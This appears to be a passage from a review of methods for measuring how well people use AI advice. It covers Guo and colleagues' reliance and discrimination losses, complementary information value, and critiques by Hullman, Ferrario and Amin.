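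Like RAIR and RSR, signal detection theory gives no estimate of the best score attainable with the information on the screen.

### Which information people leave unused

In their 2025 paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues developed a way to identify which information people overlooked, something discrimination loss does not show. They treat a person's decisions as a signal and ask how much a rational decision-maker who sees those decisions could gain from additional information.

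**Complementary information value of a signal** = best expected payoff using the person's decisions and the signal − best expected payoff using the person's decisions alone

Any information people use will affect their decisions. If a doctor already takes full account of a patient's age, her diagnoses will reflect it, and a rational decision-maker who sees her diagnoses will gain little from also learning the age. But if she ignores a blood test that predicts the disease, the test result will add a lot. The same calculation can measure how much an AI's predictions add to human decisions, or human decisions to the AI's predictions.

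Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022), in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The total available information consisted of the AI's estimates, the human judgments from both rounds and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's estimates contained about 65% of the total information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. People's judgments after seeing the AI's estimates contained about 30%, less than half the value of the estimates themselves.

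The people and the AI relied on different video features. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to the human judgments than to the AI's, so people were making less use of flicker than the AI was. With the AI's help, they used flicker only slightly more and the other features hardly any more. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people were simply relying on the AI without processing the rest of the information. But that can't fully explain the result, because people who copied the AI's estimates would have given answers containing the full 65%.

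They also compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with five AI models, using blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. Each model added at least 20% of the total information value to the reports, and the reports added some information value to each model. But the analysis reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which probably makes the radiologists look less informed than they were.

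### Testing whether this information helps

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with 421 people to see whether pointing people to such information improves their decisions. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The screen listed six features of each house. Two of them, the year of remodeling and a rating of the materials and finish, were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so that people could not easily interpret them.

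One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. They estimated that the six-feature AI's predictions could reduce a rational decision-maker's average error by 4.61 percentage points beyond what human guesses alone allowed, compared with 2.00 for the four-feature AI.

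One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a standard SHAP explanation, which lists how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the predicted price. A third group saw the SHAP figures with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from human guesses. The researchers had identified this missing information using earlier guesses by other people. The table gives the average reduction in error between the first and second guesses, in percentage points.

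| | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights helped by about one percentage point, a statistically significant improvement over both alternatives. Participants who saw them did not end up closer to the AI's predictions on average, so the benefit did not come from copying the AI more. With the four-feature AI, participants who saw the highlights improved by about one percentage point less than the others. Highlights may distract people when the AI adds little to what they could work out themselves.

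The experiment gives weaker evidence that complementary information value predicts which AI will help people more. Averaged over the three displays, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature AI and 5.96 with the four-feature AI, a difference that was not significant. Without highlights, the four-feature AI helped slightly more. The extra information seems to have helped only when the display showed people where it was.

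Guo and colleagues also checked the prediction on existing data from 1,088 people who did four tasks with AI advice. The AI's predictions could add the most information in a task about art, followed by tasks on sarcasm, census data and cities. The advice reduced people's errors most in the art task and second most in the sarcasm task, but it helped more than twice as much with cities as with census data, the reverse of the order expected from the information values.

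## How far can its measurements be trusted?

The two losses depend on an estimate of what a rational decision-maker could have known. If the estimate overstates that knowledge, the losses again include the hindsight that Guo and colleagues wanted to remove.

### When the benchmark knows the answers

In the example of 100 disagreements, treating every case as a different signal raises the upper estimate of the rational benchmark from 0.76 to 1.00. It also lowers the appropriate reliance level from 80% to 64%, because the simulated agent follows the AI's advice only in the 64 cases where that advice was right.

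A participant who made the best possible use of the screen would now look flawed. She follows the AI 80 times and scores 0.76. If the simulated agent also had to follow the AI 80 times, it would pick all 64 cases where the AI was right and only 16 where it was wrong, for a score of 0.84. Since the value of rational complementation is now 0.36, the participant gets a reliance loss of 0.44 and a discrimination loss of 0.22. The researcher would conclude that she over-relied, although nothing on the screen distinguished the bad advice she accepted from good advice. Outcome grading also faults people for accepting bad advice they had no way to identify.

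Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the upper estimate overfits. Their check with clustered cases helps more for some conclusions than for others.

The hotel-review results are fairly trustworthy, because overfitting can only make the rational and mis-reliant benchmarks look too high. The rational benchmark was still barely above the baseline, and the mis-reliant benchmark was below it. Correcting for overfitting would lower both, which would strengthen both findings.

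The law-school result is more vulnerable to a benchmark that is too high, which would exaggerate how much room participants had to improve. The clustered estimate is meant to prevent this, but it may not work here because everyone answered the same 20 questions. If the random split for cross-validation divided individual answers, every question would appear in both parts. Twenty clusters of one question each would then do equally well on both, and cross-validation would not reveal that the simulated agent had memorized the answer key. Splitting the data by question would avoid this, but with only 20 questions, the agent would have little to learn from.

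More data would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the text of a law-school question determines its answer. A rational decision-maker who sees the question and knows how questions relate to answers therefore knows the answer by definition. The benchmark is then the share of questions on which either the person or the AI was right. That is a legitimate ceiling, but discrimination loss then includes every failure to solve a logic problem, so it doesn't show that participants overlooked a clue about when to trust the AI. A benchmark based only on clues they could use, such as the AI's confidence, would be more informative for a designer.

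The benchmark depends heavily on the choice of signal, as the hotel reviews show. Guo and colleagues included the review text because the two yes-or-no verdicts alone made the signal "too small to generate a meaningful benchmark". With only the verdicts, the rational decision-maker would almost certainly have followed the much more accurate AI every time, and the value of rational complementation would have been zero. The researcher has to judge how much a careful person could have learned from each case, because the data can't fully determine it.

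### Measuring how much participants relied on the AI

A participant's reliance level depends on what she would have answered alone, which many experiments don't record. For hotel reviews and law-school questions, Guo and colleagues model that answer as a random draw from people's answers to the same case. This is adequate for the baseline, which needs only the average accuracy of unaided people, but it can distort the reliance level.

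Suppose the AI calls a review fake and half of unaided people would agree. A participant who ignores the AI will answer "fake" half the time. Whenever the drawn human recommendation is "genuine", the data show a disagreement with the AI, and in half of these cases she seems to have switched to the AI's answer. Her measured reliance level is therefore 50%, even though her real level is zero.

This error tends to make people look more reliant than they are. It therefore doesn't undermine the finding that people under-relied on the AI for hotel reviews, but it makes the finding that they over-relied on it for law-school questions less certain. Recording each participant's own answer before showing the AI's advice would solve the problem, but it might anchor them to that answer.

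The procedure for the mis-reliant rational benchmark may also understate the loss from over-reliance. The pseudocode that Guo and colleagues published in 2024 counts how often a participant followed the AI when they disagreed. It then ranks all of her cases, including those in which she and the AI agreed, and has the simulated agent follow the AI in that many cases from the top. The AI has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in an agreement, so agreements rank above disagreements in which the AI's recommendation is probably worse. The agent's excess reliance can therefore fall on agreements, where following the AI causes no loss.

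Suppose a participant sees the 100 disagreements and another 100 cases in which the two sources agree, and she always follows the AI. Her reliance loss should be 1. Under the printed procedure, the simulated agent follows the AI in the 80 disagreements where the AI is the better choice and in 20 agreements, which achieves the full rational benchmark. The procedure therefore gives her a reliance loss of 0 and classifies her whole shortfall as discrimination loss.

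In the law-school result, people seem to have followed the AI too often but lost almost nothing by it. The code behind the published figures may drop the agreements before ranking, which would leave those figures unaffected. Anyone who works from the printed version should drop the agreements.

### What the two losses can identify

Even perfectly measured losses would not show why people made mistakes. Misjudging the AI by the same amount in every case produces only reliance loss, but misjudging it in only some cases can produce both losses. Suppose a participant can tell the three groups of disagreements apart but thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right in the first group, when the actual chance is 90%. She follows it only in the 40 cases of the second group and scores 0.44. Her reliance loss is 0.67, and her discrimination loss is 2.

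Her only mistake is a wrong belief about the AI's accuracy, and accurate information would correct it. A designer who treated discrimination loss as a sign of careless reading would misjudge her.

Guo and colleagues concede part of this. They write that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or the person's own, and that their measure doesn't separate the two. They also expect that, in practice, reducing discrimination loss will probably affect reliance loss, and vice versa.

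A stricter objection is that the losses may not be evidence of bad decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can attribute lost payoff to bias only if they gave participants everything a rational agent would need to find the best decision. They illustrate this with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see a flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the AI's confidence. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them $0.50, but not how often flights are delayed or whether the confidence figure takes account of which prediction the AI made.

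Even a rational agent couldn't calculate the chance of a delay from this information. If people who also see explanations accept more bad advice, the researchers can report the difference, but they have no basis for calling it over-reliance.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them the task had a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

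The same objection applies to the reanalyses. The rational decision-maker knows how cases, outcomes and recommendations are related, while most participants in the hotel-review experiment were not even told how accurate the AI was. Part of their reliance loss therefore comes from not having this information.

The best reply is that the losses measure how much of the available payoff people missed, whatever the reason. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers can compare conditions without meeting their standard. They also cite Guo and colleagues' approach as a good way to allow for what people already know, because a person's unaided answer reflects that knowledge. On this reading, a large loss is a reason to improve the system, but it doesn't show that its users were irrational.

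Researchers who want to find the cause need to collect more data. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities as well as decisions, and paying for them under a proper scoring rule, which gives people no reason to misreport their beliefs. In a reliance experiment, the researcher could ask participants how likely they and the AI each are to be right. Even then, what looks like a particular bias may be a sign that participants misunderstood the task.

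### Answers that neither source gave

Guo and colleagues describe the rational benchmark as an upper limit on any participant's expected payoff. This is true only if the final answer must be one of the two recommendations.

Suppose that offenders of a certain kind have a 40% chance of re-arrest. A participant first estimates 30%, the algorithm estimates 50%, and she settles on 40%. The reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment scored estimates by subtracting the squared error from 1, so an answer of 30% or 50% scores 0.75 on average, while 40% scores 0.76. Someone who had to choose between the two original estimates could average only 0.75.

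Guo and colleagues list continuous answers as a limitation and leave extending the framework to them for future work. But their reanalysis includes a probability task in which people often moved towards the algorithm's estimate without adopting it. The losses for that task therefore need to be interpreted more cautiously than those for yes-or-no predictions.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), weight of advice is the only one of the usual reliance measures that extends to numerical answers. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their first answer. The participant who moved from 30% to 40% after advice of 50% has a weight of one half. This describes how far she moved, but a researcher would still have to work out how far she should have moved.

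The problem can also arise in multiple-choice tasks. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person working with an AI may choose an option that neither of them first proposed. A law-school candidate who rejects two wrong answers and finds the right one scores a point that the rational decision-maker could not. That point offsets some of the discrimination loss from other questions.

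### Choosing and combining

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that people who only choose between their own answer and the AI's can never achieve complementarity. The proof is that in any single case, the chosen answer is one of the two, so it can't be better than the better one. The same is therefore true of the average over all cases.

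Ferrario uses a different benchmark from the framework, which is why this seems to contradict it. In the framework, a rational decision-maker often achieves complementary performance just by choosing between the two answers. Ferrario requires the team to beat the better answer in each case, averaged over all cases, while Guo and colleagues require it to beat the source that is better on average. In the 100 disagreements, one of the two answers is always right, so Ferrario's benchmark is 1.00, while the better source scores 0.64. The rational decision-maker scores 0.76, which is complementary performance by the usual definition but not by Ferrario's.

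Ferrario regards both benchmarks as legitimate and recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. But the upper estimate also gave a score of 1.00 when every case was treated as its own signal. A team can match that score only by knowing which source is right each time, so it is a poor standard for judging whether people used what they knew sensibly.

A team that combines answers can sometimes beat even the stricter benchmark. If a house is worth $200,000 and the two estimates are $180,000 and $230,000, their average of $205,000 is closer than either. Ferrario proves that this can't happen with probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes if the combined figure lies between the original two. In the re-arrest example, 50% is the better estimate for anyone who is re-arrested and 30% for anyone who is not. 40% is never the best estimate in a single case, although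 it does best on average.

To beat the stricter benchmark, the combined probability has to fall outside the range between the two original probabilities, and sometimes it should. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one positive result is known, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both are positive and the two drew on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

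The framework's benchmark can be too low as well as too high. Suppose treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 50%, and the doctor and the AI, each using their own evidence, both recommend no treatment. The benchmark decision-maker can only choose between their recommendations, and so would not treat the patient. Someone who combined their evidence would put the probability above 50% and treat.

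People who combine their own evidence with the AI's may count the same evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. If the doctor and the AI have both read the same X-ray, for example, the AI's agreement adds little, but the doctor may treat it as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake when estimating a quantity. The key factor is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

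When the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always makes the person more accurate. Above one half, advice from a weak AI makes her less accurate, because the double-counting reduces accuracy by more than the new information raises it. With an overlap of two-thirds, and a person whose own evidence is as precise as her prior knowledge, the formulas give complementary performance, in which she does better with the AI than either would alone, only if the AI's evidence is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as hers. If the AI is weaker than this, she does better alone, and if it is stronger, she should leave the decision to it. When the overlap is above three-quarters, complementary performance is impossible.

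These results are theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work. But the results describe a mistake that the two losses could easily fail to detect, because much of the harm from double-counting occurs when the person and the AI agree, and the reliance level excludes those cases.

### Small gains and other stakes

Both losses are divided by the value of rational complementation, so they become very large when that value is small. A participant who scores 0.06 below the benchmark has a total loss of 0.5 if the value is 0.12, and 6 if it is 0.01. If the value is zero, the losses are undefined.

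The researcher divides both of a participant's losses by the same number, so the division doesn't affect which loss is larger. But it makes conditions with different benchmarks harder to compare, and in the hotel reviews a small estimation error could change the losses a great deal. Reporting the differences in raw payoff as well would solve most of the problem.

Choosing well may not be worth the effort when there is little to gain from it. If each correct answer in the 100 disagreements earns ten cents, reading every case perfectly earns only 1.2 cents more per case than accepting all of the AI's advice. A participant who accepts all of it has a reliance loss of 1, but she may have reasonably decided that her time was worth more than the extra 1.2 cents per case.

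Ferrario and colleagues make a broader version of this objection against measures of complementarity based only on accuracy. A team may become more accurate only through slow, tiring work, or may make more errors about some groups of people while its average accuracy improves. It may also become harder to hold anyone accountable. They add that such measures require knowing the correct answers, so a doctor can't use them to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her.

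The framework can address some of these concerns because it works with any scoring rule. A researcher could deduct points for time spent, or penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm, and recalculate the benchmark. But participants need to know the rule when they decide. Otherwise, the researcher judges them by a goal they weren't pursuing. Hullman and colleagues found that only seven of the 39 studies clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to evaluate their answers. A researcher can still change the rule afterwards if the experiment collected participants' probability estimates under a proper scoring rule, because those estimates show which decisions their beliefs would support under the new payoffs.
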